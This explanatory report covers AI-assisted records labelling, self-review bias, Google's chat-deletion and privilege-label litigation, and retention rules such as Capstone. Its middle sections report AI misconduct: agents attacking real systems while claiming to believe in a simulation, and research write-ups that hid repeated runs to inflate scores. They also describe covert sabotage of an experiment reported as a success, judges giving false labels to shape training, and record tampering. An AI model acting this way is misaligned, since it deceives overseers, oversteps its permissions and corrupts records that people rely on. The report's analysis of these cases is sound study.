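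| What the reviewer had | F1 |
|---|---|
| The text alone, in a fresh session | 28.6% |
| The whole conversation, one review | 27.1% |
| The text and the original prompt, in a fresh session | 23.8% |
| The whole conversation, two reviews | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but its small lead over a single review in the same session could be chance. Song originally reported a significant advantage but withdrew that conclusion after finding that the records of one test run could not be verified. All four methods missed more than 70% of the errors.

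Self-review can also be too harsh. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones and did not become significantly more accurate. A reviewer from another model family detected fewer errors but improved accuracy. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review. Similarly, a critic in the Clinton papers experiment removed many correct labels. The way an organisation words the request may determine whether a model approves or rejects too much.

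### The case for letting the author label

The best argument for self-labelling is that the system that wrote the text has the most information about it. Unlike a labeller that sees only the final answer, it has the official's prompt, the files they pasted in, any search results and whatever they said about the purpose.

That information matters for records because the purpose of a chat often determines its retention class. Details such as a memo's sender and recipient helped ChatGPT recognise deliberative paragraphs in the Clinton papers.

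Self-labelling also has practical advantages. Labelling in the same conversation can take less computation, because the computer can reuse work it has already done on the text. The assistant can ask the official about the purpose while the official is still there. It can also use search results and intermediate steps that may be lost when the conversation ends if the platform doesn't save them.

A defender of self-labelling could also argue that the bias in Khullar and colleagues' experiment might not affect retention, because a class such as "transitory" doesn't rate an output's quality the way calling a patch correct does. This is a reasonable objection to applying their results too broadly, though nobody has tested it.

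The model that wrote an output may have information that a separate labeller lacks, but this is a better reason to give the labeller that information than to have the model choose the label. The platform can copy the prompt, sources and stated purpose into a new conversation for a separate labeller to examine. Khullar and colleagues say that moving the record of the interaction and the action to a new context is a relatively easy way for developers to avoid the failures in their experiment. Self-labelling has an advantage only where the platform can't save or transfer something the model had.

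### What a separate labeller needs

| Material | What it helps decide | Where it can come from |
|---|---|---|
| The full exchange, presented as a document | Which passages contain facts, advice or instructions | The chat platform |
| Files and search results, with their existing labels | Whether a detail was already public or confidential | The platform's logs |
| The user's office, the task and the intended recipients | The retention class, and whether the text is internal | Fixed fields that the platform or user fills in |
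| The retention schedule and definitions of exemptions | Which labels exist and what they require | The records office |
| Later sharing, approval and legal holds | Whether an earlier label is still correct | Email, document and legal systems |

The labeller should not see the author's proposed label before making its own decision. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges tools to check another AI agent's work, along with a false note that attributed a preliminary assessment to an authority. A single note led a judge to reverse up to 40% of its correct verdicts, even though it had collected decisive evidence. Simple countermeasures reduced this effect but did not remove it. A self-assigned label could influence a second labeller in the same way, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the label was right.

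The official's remarks are harder to handle, because a remark like "this is just brainstorming" both states a purpose and suggests a label. An organisation could run the labeller twice in separate conversations, once with the remarks and once without, and have a person review any output whose two labels differ. If the remarks change most labels, staff will need to decide how much weight to give them.

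The original assistant could also supply facts instead of a label. For example, it might list the files it used and flag that one mentions a child's health. The list could be incomplete even if the assistant didn't deliberately misreport anything, so automatic logs are a better source where they exist. An assistant that failed to recognise a detail as medical would also leave it out.

A copy of the same model might recognise its own style even in a fresh context. *Mitigating collusive self preference by redaction* reports that training a model to recognise its own text tripled the rate of harmful self-preference. Disguising the author's style might help, but a records labeller needs the original wording to judge whether an instruction or recommendation is deliberative. Using another developer's model avoids this conflict, but the organisation must be allowed to send that developer the conversation.

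### From patches to retention classes

Khullar and colleagues did not test retention classes or exemptions, and they describe their datasets and prompts as simple. They also did not study long conversations, such as one in which an official revises a policy over an afternoon. The bias could be larger in such conversations because the model has produced more of the work, or smaller because the relevant passage is further back.

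The results probably apply best to sensitivity labels, because judging how much harm an answer could do if it became public is similar to judging how risky an action was. If the same bias applies, models would tend to label their own answers as less sensitive than they are, and some answers that should be restricted would be released. The closest example is the emails in which a model disclosed confidential documents, though there the model was judging its decision to send information, not the sensitivity of its wording.

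The experiment applies less directly to exemptions. Part of an exemption decision concerns foreseeable harm, where the same leniency could matter. But when a model judges whether a passage is deliberative, it has no obvious reason to find either answer more flattering.

For retention, even the direction of any bias is unclear. An assistant might treat its comparison of two repair policies as routine help and choose a short period, or overrate the comparison's importance and choose a long one. Neither tendency would matter if the label depended mainly on what the official did later, which the assistant can't see in any format.

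An organisation could test for the bias before agreeing on an answer key. It would ask the assistant to label several hundred of its own chats twice, once in the original conversation and once in a fresh context, with the same facts available both times. It would then check whether the labels that changed gave less protection in one format, meaning a lower sensitivity label or a shorter retention period. Without a bias, about half the changes should go each way. If 20 labels changed, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

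Such a split would show that the format affected the labels, but not which labels were right. To find that out, a records officer would have to label the same chats without seeing either answer. Having another developer's model label the chats in a fresh context would help show whether the remaining errors came from the conversation or from the original model's misunderstandings.

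## What AI agents report about their own conduct

In the experiments on self-attribution bias, the models gained nothing by giving a lenient rating, but a records label can have consequences for the system that assigns it. The label may determine whether anyone keeps a conversation, audits it or uses it to train the next version of the model. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, is tidying a housing agency's shared drive and, against its instructions, deletes a folder of tenants' complaints. If it labels the session "transitory", the log may be deleted within a month, but if it labels the session as evidence of an incident, engineers will read the log and may retrain the model.

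It is unclear whether a model would choose the first label because of what follows from the second. None of the cases below shows a model falsifying a retention label, but in one 2026 experiment several models gave a false label of another kind after reasoning about how their developer would use the label.

### Four causes of a false report

| Cause | What happens | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
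| Honest error | The model lacks a fact or misreads it | It makes the same mistake in a fresh context with nothing at stake |
| Favourable bias | The model can read the evidence correctly but reads it too generously when its own work is involved | Its answer changes when it sees the same evidence outside the original conversation |
| A habit learned from reward | Training rewarded reports that looked successful, so the model writes them that way | The habit grows during training and weakens when developers change what they reward |
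| Deliberate concealment | The model has the correct answer but gives another because of what the correct one would lead to | Its answer changes when only the consequence or the audience changes |

The causes can overlap, but they need different remedies. More information can correct an honest error, and a fresh context may reduce a favourable bias. Neither would do much about concealment, since the model already has the right answer. A model's written reasoning can help distinguish the causes, though it doesn't always include everything that affects the model's answers.

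### An invented tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and one of those pages had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

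Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of action and three others, in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-browsing tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

The tip was plainly false, but the published facts don't show that the model meant to hide anything. It may have treated the form as one more example to fill in. If so, it would probably also have labelled the session as routine testing, and that label would not have alerted anyone.

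The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The public learned of it 83 days later, when Anthropic published its report. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic has described in more detail how it found four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic says a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others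 as severe.

The first stage of that search relied on transcripts that still existed, rather than on any model's account of what it had done. Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. If a federal agency's AI agent had caused such an incident and marked the session transitory, the transcript could have been deleted before anyone looked. Under King County's 30-day setting, a transcript like the one behind the police tip would also have been deleted.

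### What a model said it believed

Anthropic initially reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It based this on the models' written reasoning, in which they regularly described the internet as simulated. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

The most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic later showed other copies of the model the outputs from the incident one at a time, and they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly reached that judgement for only 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, so honest error does not fully explain its behaviour. The gap is consistent with a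 bias towards the favourable conclusion, because the model could justify continuing only if it was in a simulation.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be doing real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when told its answer was a private note that operators would not read. Changing an answer to suit the audience is one sign of concealment, but the effect was modest, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. None of the models in the four incidents tried to conceal evidence of their actions.

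Anthropic searched its training records to check whether training had rewarded the habit. It found examples of biased reasoning, but they didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward such reasoning. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

A second AI system can inherit the first one's bias. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. A separate labeller should therefore judge an agent's actions and their results before it reads the agent's explanation. Controls outside the labelling system can also provide some protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that, when a model unexpectedly obtains internet access, blocks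 the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Research write-ups that left out the failures

A report can mislead without containing a false sentence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new method for training AI models. Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method that neither model had seen, and Fable 5's produced no improvement.

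Both models reported better results than they had achieved. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave chance more opportunities to produce a good score. Suppose a useless method and the existing method are equally good, so that any difference between runs is luck. One run of the useless method will beat one run of the existing method half the time. The best of *n* runs will beat it with probability

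*n* / (*n* + 1),

which is 91% for ten runs.

The transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the models' reasoning showed that their methods were based on it.

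Owen and Bye think the repeated runs were probably reward hacking, meaning getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They leave open whether the models were cheating on purpose, confused or incoherent. Researchers could try to separate habit from concealment by telling the models that a reader would check every run, or that repeats carried no penalty, and seeing whether the write-ups changed, though a habit might persist in either case.

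This case shows a weakness in ordinary retention rules. Under the US federal schedule, the transcript of an agent's work looks like an intermediary record of the final report. Here the final report was misleading, and the evidence was in the transcript. Even an accurate labeller could classify the transcript as intermediary if it didn't know the report had left something out. An organisation that relies on agents' reports should therefore keep the transcripts at least until someone independent has checked the reports against them.

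The wording of the request can also affect what an agent discloses. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in a simulated AI laboratory whose research agent had objected to an experiment. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment so that it had no effect, then reported that the experiment had completed successfully. It disclosed the change only when the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved settings and whether the summary had left out any changes.

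Gemini acted covertly in 11 of 20 runs. The other 11 models did so in one of 220 runs, although many intervened openly. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that the situation might be a test, so it could behave differently in real work. Still, the episode suggests that it would help to ask an agent specific questions at the end of a session, such as whether it changed or deleted any files, and not only for a summary or a label. Staff can check the answers against the logs.

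### Labels that changed with their consequences

A model can adjust a label to influence training only if it considers training at all. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research found that one model occasionally does so unprompted. In transcripts from standard tests that mentioned neither training nor future models, GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

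In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developer wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep those goals and act on them later. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the pattern grew out of reward-seeking during training, so a learned habit may develop into something closer to strategy. They do not report that GLM-5.3 falsified a label.

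Lynch and colleagues tested whether such reasoning changes labels. They gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on moral grounds, an operator's instruction to help with experiments meant to distress AI models or to help maintain a mass surveillance system. The judges had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

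The researchers varied only the prompt's description of how the label would be used. In one version, the developer would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to discourage similar behaviour in future models, so a truthful label would help train away the refusals. Claude Mythos Preview gave the false label in 85.6% of calls in this version. This fell to 27.8% when the prompt included no consequence, and to 16.7% when the "compliant" label would discourage the behaviour instead. For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence cut false labels from 74.4% to 3.3%.

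Let *q*(*c*) be the share of false labels under consequence *c*. The effect of the consequence is then

*q*(truth discourages refusals) − *q*(truth protects refusals),

which is 69 percentage points for Mythos Preview and 71 for Opus 4.8. Mistakes that have nothing to do with the consequence should be about equally common in both terms, so they cancel out. This is much better evidence of deliberate mislabelling than the reasoning alone, although the reasoning pointed the same way. Mythos Preview wrote in one case that "a literal answer would be NON-COMPLIANT" and then gave the other label.

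Models from other developers gave the false label in only 1% to 14% of calls. These rates don't show that those models are more honest in general, because the researchers had selected transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important and had not searched as hard for subjects that might lead the other models to mislabel. The judges were also labelling another model's conduct, although Opus 4.8 sometimes treated the label as a way to shape its own future versions.

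Some judges had called a refusal compliant because it followed the developer's ethical guidelines. It helped when the researchers specified that any refusal or delay was non-compliant, whatever the reason. Mythos Preview's false labels fell to 6.7%, but it now gave no usable label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time.

The researchers also tried adding a formal option to decline while keeping the original definition. The Claude judges mostly declined, and none gave the correct label. False labels still ranged from 4.4% for Mythos Preview to 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6. A records office could send declined items to a person. It should also track which subjects the labeller declines, since a labeller that declines every awkward chat leaves the hardest ones unlabelled.

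In a smaller test, the model audited another model, then wrote a report and assigned the label. When a truthful label would lead to training that removed refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the false label in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven, and GPT-5.4 in none. In one of these runs, Opus 4.6 described the refusal accurately and then labelled it compliant. An organisation could look for such contradictions by having another model assign a label from the written description and comparing the two labels.

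The experiment applies most directly to labels that select conversations for training, audit or investigation. Most retention classes have no such obvious effect on the model. An organisation can reduce the problem by not using retention labels to decide which conversations go into training. Not telling the model how a label will be used is a weaker safeguard, because the model may infer this from the task.

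Sometimes the true record is unwelcome to the user instead. In another of the study's simulations, a company founder asked an AI agent to remove a line showing a $35,000 payment to himself, saying it was outdated. GPT-5.5 replaced it with a vaguer entry. Across 20 runs per model, GPT-5.5 tampered with company records in 13 and DeepSeek V4 in all 20, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Being outdated is also a common reason for assigning a record to a short retention class, so a labeller should check that claim against the file before accepting it.

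### Training a model to admit what it did

Developers can try to make self-reports more truthful. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit simple factual mistakes. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each in two short conversations, 770 in total. The assistant answers correctly in one and falsely in the other. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant responds honestly.

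In self-report fine-tuning, the researchers train the model on the false answers as well as the admissions. By doing so, they deliberately make it less accurate on such questions so that it learns to admit its own mistakes.

The researchers then gave the model four tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns. In each, the model had an ordinary assignment and another aim that its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) told it to keep secret. In one task, the assignment was to arrange travel for conference visitors, and the secret aim was to book only one airline, even though its flights cost far more. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model to choose between two statements, one of which was "I have hidden goals beyond helping the user."

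Before the training, the model never admitted to a hidden aim, so its F1 score was 0. Afterwards its F1 score was 0.98, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of runs without a hidden aim. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details of the aim, depending on the task, compared with none before the training. The trained model still confessed when the researchers gave it an innocent cover story to use instead.

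The results were weakest when the model was asked whether it was doing something that could cause harm. Li and colleagues give two possible reasons. Some of the aims, such as booking expensive flights, were undesirable but not obviously harmful, and earlier training may have made the model reluctant to describe itself as harmful. Sensitivity labels also depend on a judgement about harm, so the method might help less with them than with factual questions, such as whether the agent sent a file outside the organisation.

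A confession also shows what the model was instructed to do but not whether it succeeded. The models achieved their hidden aims in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, so an auditor would still need the log. This training also can't be expected to correct honest errors, because a model can't report a mistake it doesn't recognise.

False confessions could become a problem in routine use, because hidden aims should be much rarer in an organisation's chats than in the test, where half the runs had one. If one chat in 1,000 had a hidden aim, a method with 97% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce roughly ten false confessions for each real one.

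The hidden aims all came from the system prompt, so the study is limited evidence about aims that a model acquires in training. But secret instructions are a realistic risk in records work. If an operator told a labeller to put embarrassing chats in a short retention class and not to mention it, an auditor could question the labeller about its instructions. The auditor would need access to a model with this training, and the operator might control which model the organisation uses.

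## Google's privilege labels and disappearing chats

An operator can bias records labels in its own favour without giving anyone secret instructions. For more than a decade, Google's software deleted many internal chats after a day unless employees chose to keep them. Employees also marked ordinary emails as legally privileged. Three federal judges hearing antitrust cases against the company criticised its handling of evidence. People made these decisions, so the cases are evidence about incentives and default settings, not about how accurately a model classifies.

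### History off

In September 2008 Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, sent employees a memo asking them to "think twice before you write about hot topics" and announcing that "off the record" would become the default in the company's chat program, to "help avoid inadvertent retention of instant messages". From then on, Google permanently deleted a chat after 24 hours if history was off. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* reproduces much of the evidence. Edelman is a longtime critic of Google, and many of the passages he quotes are from its opponents' briefs, not from judges' findings.

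A legal hold should have stopped the deletion, but Google relied on employees under a hold to turn chat history on when they discussed a relevant topic. They had to decide during each conversation whether it might matter to a complex lawsuit. Texas, which is also suing Google, says the company gave this instruction only from October 2021 and never audited whether employees followed it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testified that he knew the chats disappeared after a day even if a hold required him to keep them.

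Some employees used the setting deliberately. Google's training described an off-the-record chat as "better than sending the email" because the company did not retain it. According to the Justice Department, one employee under a hold proposed discussing ad-targeting policy in a chat with "history off" and leaving out a colleague because he was also under a hold.

### Emails marked as privileged

Employees also marked emails as privileged, or copied in a lawyer, when they didn't want legal advice. Pichai admitted that he had marked emails as privileged just to show that they were confidential, which is the purpose of a sensitivity label.

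Google withheld many such emails from its opponents, and the Justice Department says Google later downgraded its privilege claims on more than 40,000 documents. The corrections caused long delays, but they were possible because the emails, unlike deleted chats, still existed. Other companies face similar accusations. In September 2026 a California judge ordered Meta to recheck its privilege labels on 300 documents, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The plaintiffs had pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege.

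### Three judges and one sanction

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. If a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve evidence it had a duty to keep, and the loss harmed the other side, the court may order measures to repair the harm. The court may presume, or let a jury presume, that the lost evidence was unfavourable to that party only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

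| | Google Play | Search | Advertising technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | James Donato | Amit Mehta | Leonie Brinkema |
| Who decided the facts | A jury | The judge | The judge |
| View of the chats | Google "willfully" failed to preserve them | The failure "might" warrant sanctions | "Systematic disregard" of the rules on lost evidence |
| View of intent | The failure was intentional | No finding | Severe criticism at a hearing |
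| View of the privilege labels | "Frankly astonishing abuse" | No ruling on sanctions | Misuse that "may well be sanctionable" |
| Sanction | Jurors could hold the missing chats against Google | None | None |

In the Google Play case, Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, accused Google of monopolising the distribution of Android apps. Judge Donato held a hearing with witnesses solely about the chats. In January 2023 he remarked that Google had left preservation to "the discretion of each individual who received a hold notice", as quoted in Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*. A post-trial order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) repeats his conclusion that the failure to preserve the chats was wilful. He had instructed the jurors that they could, but did not have to, infer that the deleted chats were unfavourable to Google,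 and he called this instruction "reasonable and proportionate". Dechert's *Historic Jury Verdict Finds Google Monopolized Google Play Store and Google Play* (2023) reports that the jury found for Epic in December 2023, but nobody can tell how much the instruction contributed to the verdict.

Mehta was more cautious in the Justice Department's case over Google's search engine. He first ruled that he could not decide from the record whether Google had intended to deprive the government of the chats, or whether it had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them. He asked to see the company's hold notices and ordered declarations from 20 employees about their habits. In August 2024 he ruled that Google had broken antitrust law. He said he did not need to rule on its handling of evidence to reach that decision, but he wrote of "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail".

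That same month, at a hearing in the advertising case, Brinkema called the Walker memo an "incredible smoking gun" and said the company's history would affect how far she could believe it about its intent. She ruled against Google in April 2025 but did not sanction it for the chats. Her remedies, which became public in September 2026, concern how Google runs its advertising tools. Google must share data with rival ad exchanges and accept a court-appointed monitor, but it keeps the business intact (Montoya, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, 2026).

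The type of trial probably explains much of the difference in outcomes. An instruction about missing evidence can change a jury's view, but Mehta and Brinkema decided the facts themselves and found enough other evidence against Google. Google lost all three cases, so they don't show what a court would do if an opponent needed the deleted chats to win.

A jury may still consider the question again. In May 2025, publishers and other plaintiffs suing Google in New York asked to file motions for an adverse inference. In August 2026, Google was still opposing the publishers' demands for more evidence about its privilege labels, according to Law360's *Google Says Publishers Can't Get 'Fake Privilege' Discovery*. The judge has since allowed jury trials on the harm to major publishers, according to Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026).

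### Google's defence, and what it changed

Google has denied mishandling evidence, according to New India Abroad's *In landmark Google ruling a warning to companies about preserving evidence*. In court it argued that it had taken reasonable steps, that Rule 37(e) "does not call for perfection", and that its opponents had objected too late. It also said they had not explained why the chats would contain anything missing from the "massive corpus" of emails, contracts and other documents they had received.

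Part of this defence is reasonable. Most workplace chat is trivial, and a company that expects no lawsuit may usually delete it quickly. The argument that the chats contained nothing unique is weaker, because Google had encouraged employees to move sensitive subjects out of email. The Justice Department also quoted an internal Google analysis, which found "a higher likelihood that sensitive information is being discussed" when chat history was off.

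In February 2023, Google began to preserve all chats of employees under a legal hold, so those employees no longer had to judge which of their messages were relevant. Google made the change seven days after the government said it would seek sanctions, which suggests that the technical obstacles were small. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) argued that Google should have done so in May 2019, when the company first expected the search lawsuit.

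### Why the loss is hard to prove

Brinkema pointed out that the default determines which decisions leave a record. If Google had saved chats by default, an employee would have had to choose to delete one, and the government could have asked why. With the opposite default, she said, "everything is deleted unless it's saved". An employee who did nothing might have been hiding something or might never have thought about the setting.

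Google's employees could lose their chats without changing a setting. Intent is much easier to prove when someone has changed one, as a 2026 ruling shows. Judge Susan Illston found that Karen Evans, a former acting head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, had intentionally destroyed messages on Signal, an app whose messages can delete themselves. Evans had shortened the deletion timer on one chat on 11 March 2026, after becoming a defendant in the case. Illston presumed that the lost messages were unfavourable to the government, according to Burris in *Trump officials caught 'intentionally destroying' evidence during court battle*.

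Google's opponents have estimated how many messages are missing. An expert for Texas examined a log produced by Google and calculated that at least 18,566 of 21,269 messages, or 87%, were gone. No employee in the log had personally switched chat history on. In the federal advertising case, the Justice Department found that the number of substantive chats from two witnesses rose eightfold after Google suspended the deletion. If the witnesses had been writing about as much before the suspension, seven of every eight of their earlier chats, or 87.5%, had disappeared. The close match between the estimates may be partly luck, since they cover different people and periods.

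Neither estimate shows what the messages contained, and the surviving ones may not be representative. Suppose employees write 10,000 chats, of which 200 would damage the company. If they save 13% of the harmless chats but only 1% of the damaging ones, 1,274 harmless chats and two damaging ones survive. The damaging share falls from 2% to 0.16%, so an investigator who relied on the surviving chats would underestimate it by a factor of about 13. Mehta remarked that the search case lacked the openly anticompetitive messages found in earlier monopoly cases. He was not surprised, because Google had so effectively trained its employees not to create "bad" evidence.

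### An operator's choices when a model does the labelling

When an AI labels the documents, a model makes the decision instead of the employee, but the operator still writes the instructions, sets the default and chooses the model. The labels can therefore favour the operator even if the model has no preference of its own. This differs from the experiment in which models gave false labels to influence training.

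The default matters most for doubtful chats. Suppose a county's labeller estimates the probability *p* that a chat is evidence of a decision and should be kept. Let *L* be the cost of deleting such a chat and *K* the cost of keeping one needlessly. The expected cost is *pL* if the county deletes the chat and (1 − *p*)*K* if it keeps it, so keeping is cheaper when

*p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*).

If a wrongful deletion does 99 times as much harm as needless storage, the county should keep every chat with more than a 1% probability of needing to be kept. But the public bears most of the harm from a wrongful deletion. If the county counts only its own share, and that share is a ninth of the harm from needless storage, it will keep only the chats with a probability above 90%. When a chat would embarrass the county, deletion may even benefit the county, which would then delete the chat whatever the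 probability.

Now suppose the labeller has sorted 10,000 chats. It gives 500 of them a probability of 95%, 2,000 a probability of 15%, and the rest practically zero. If these estimates are accurate, about 775 chats need keeping. With the 1% threshold, the county keeps all 775, along with 1,725 that it could have deleted. With the 90% threshold and the same estimates, it keeps only 475 of the 775, a recall of 61%.

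An operator could get the second result without writing an incriminating instruction. "Mark chats as transitory unless they clearly document a decision" sounds like a sensible way to reduce clutter. The operator could also try several models, buy the one that marked the most chats for deletion, and give storage costs as the reason. In litigation, it may not have to reveal the error rates, as LinkedIn's opponents found.

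Employees could also influence the labels. Some might begin every chat with "just brainstorming", much as Google's employees copied in lawyers. A labeller trained on Google's original privilege decisions might even label a message privileged just because a lawyer was copied in.

These are inferences from incentives, since the Google rulings concern people and no AI system chose which chats to delete. Google's employees made separate decisions, and some may have been more careful than others, whereas one instruction to a model affects every chat. A biased instruction would therefore affect more chats, but it would also leave a single text for an auditor to find.

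### Inspecting the instructions and rerunning the labels

A model's decisions are easier to test than an employee's if the operator has kept the necessary material. Mehta had to ask 20 people about their habits, and people may forget or misremember why they left a setting alone. An auditor could give a model the same 500 chats again, reverse the default in its instructions and count how many labels changed. They could then check whether the original instruction had mainly removed chats that were awkward for the operator. The auditor might need several runs, because a model can give different answers to the same input.

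Getting access to a labeller's prompt may be the bigger problem. Google's instructions were also written down, but Walker wrote his memo in 2008 and, according to Edelman, the basic problem emerged only in 2022, during the Google Play litigation. Operators may resist disclosing the prompt, especially since some lawyers already advise treating review prompts as protected work product.

AI labelling could also complicate proof of intent, because an operator could attribute each deletion to the model. A court would then have to look for intent in the model's instructions and the default retention setting, much as Brinkema looked for it in the Walker memo. If the operator kept dated versions of both, the court could see whether anyone changed them after a lawsuit became likely.

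Rerunning a decision also requires the chat, the same version of the model and whatever other information the model had. If the operator has deleted the chat, an auditor can read the instructions but can't find out whether the label was right. An organisation could preserve some evidence by having software set aside a random 1% of the items marked for deletion, in a store that the operator can't edit. If Google had done this with the messages in the Texas log, about 186 of the 18,566 missing ones would have survived. If a fifth of those were relevant to the lawsuit, the share among all the missing messages would probably be between 14% and 26%. The two sides could then have used actual examples to argue about what the chats contained.

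## Rules that settle retention without asking the model

Google eventually stopped asking employees under a legal hold to judge which chats to keep, and kept them all. An organisation can similarly use a fact outside the model's control to decide how long to keep an AI output or how closely to guard it. That fact might be the user's job, the AI system's purpose, the label on a source document or an alarm from a separate classifier. The rule based on the user's job comes from a US policy on email, and the other three already apply to AI systems or soon will.

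### Email that agencies keep by job title

The US National Archives introduced its Capstone approach in 2013, when agencies had far more email than their staff could sort. *Rival records management models in an era of partial automation* (Lappin, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the White House sent or received 32 million emails under Bill Clinton and more than 300 million under Barack Obama. Agencies typically expected staff to choose a retention class for each message. The National Archives' *White Paper on The Capstone Approach and Capstone GRS* (2015) warns that staff making these choices could destroy temporary email too soon or keep it far too long.

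Under Capstone, an agency decides how long to keep email based on the account holder's position, so nobody has to read the messages. As a result, the agency keeps a routine email from a cabinet secretary longer than an important one from a junior analyst.

| Account holder | How long the agency keeps the email |
|---|---|
| Senior officials and others in mission-critical posts | Permanently |
| Most other staff | 7 years |
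| Non-supervisory support and administrative staff | 3 years |

An agency lists its permanent positions on a form that the National Archives must approve. The agency may keep other email longer if its business requires this, but it must justify its own schedule to the National Archives to keep that email for less time.

A similar rule for AI chats would not depend on how staff later use an answer, because the agency knows an employee's position when a chat begins. But the current rule was not written for AI assistants. The National Archives' *GRS 6.1, Email and Other Electronic Messages Managed Under a Capstone Approach* (2026), a draft revision from June, covers email and allows agencies to add text messages and similar chats between people. An agency wanting to include AI chats would probably need its own schedule, and some of those chats would not be records under the federal test.

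Critics doubt that a senior official's account contains everything important. Lappin (2013), in *Why NARA has no option but to preserve significant e-mail accounts*, points out that Capstone depends on every major discussion leaving a trace there. Suppose a housing analyst uses AI to compare two repair policies and emails the director only the one they choose. The rejected policy stays in the analyst's account, and the agency may delete it after seven years.

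Lappin also notes that accounts contain so much private correspondence that an agency can't simply give a successor access to a former official's email. Staff therefore still have to file important messages elsewhere. Capstone doesn't sort email by activity, so a historian studying one housing policy would have to gather the records from several people's accounts. Some archivists have worried that they would receive large volumes of insignificant email.

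The National Archives found that agencies had chosen their permanent positions inconsistently. The draft revision would cut the number of permanent positions, now more than 19,500, by an estimated 10%. Some would lose permanent status because their superiors' accounts already contain most of their email. An agency that keeps fewer accounts permanently relies more on the assumption that Lappin questioned.

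Employees also keep some discretion. The 2015 white paper allows agencies to give staff time to delete non-record messages before the system captures them, and under the draft revision, agencies would be expected to remove personal and transitory messages from permanent accounts. An official could misuse that time to hide something. Even so, Information Today reports that the Council of State Archivists recommends Capstone because busy staff organise their email to suit themselves rather than the archives.

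### Event logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires organisations to keep logs for "high-risk" AI systems, a category based on what a system is for. It includes many systems used in recruitment, policing and decisions about public benefits. It would probably include a system that helps decide which families qualify for housing benefit, but not a chat assistant that helps an official draft a repair policy, even if the policy affected as many families.

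Three articles matter most:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Article 26(6)** sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

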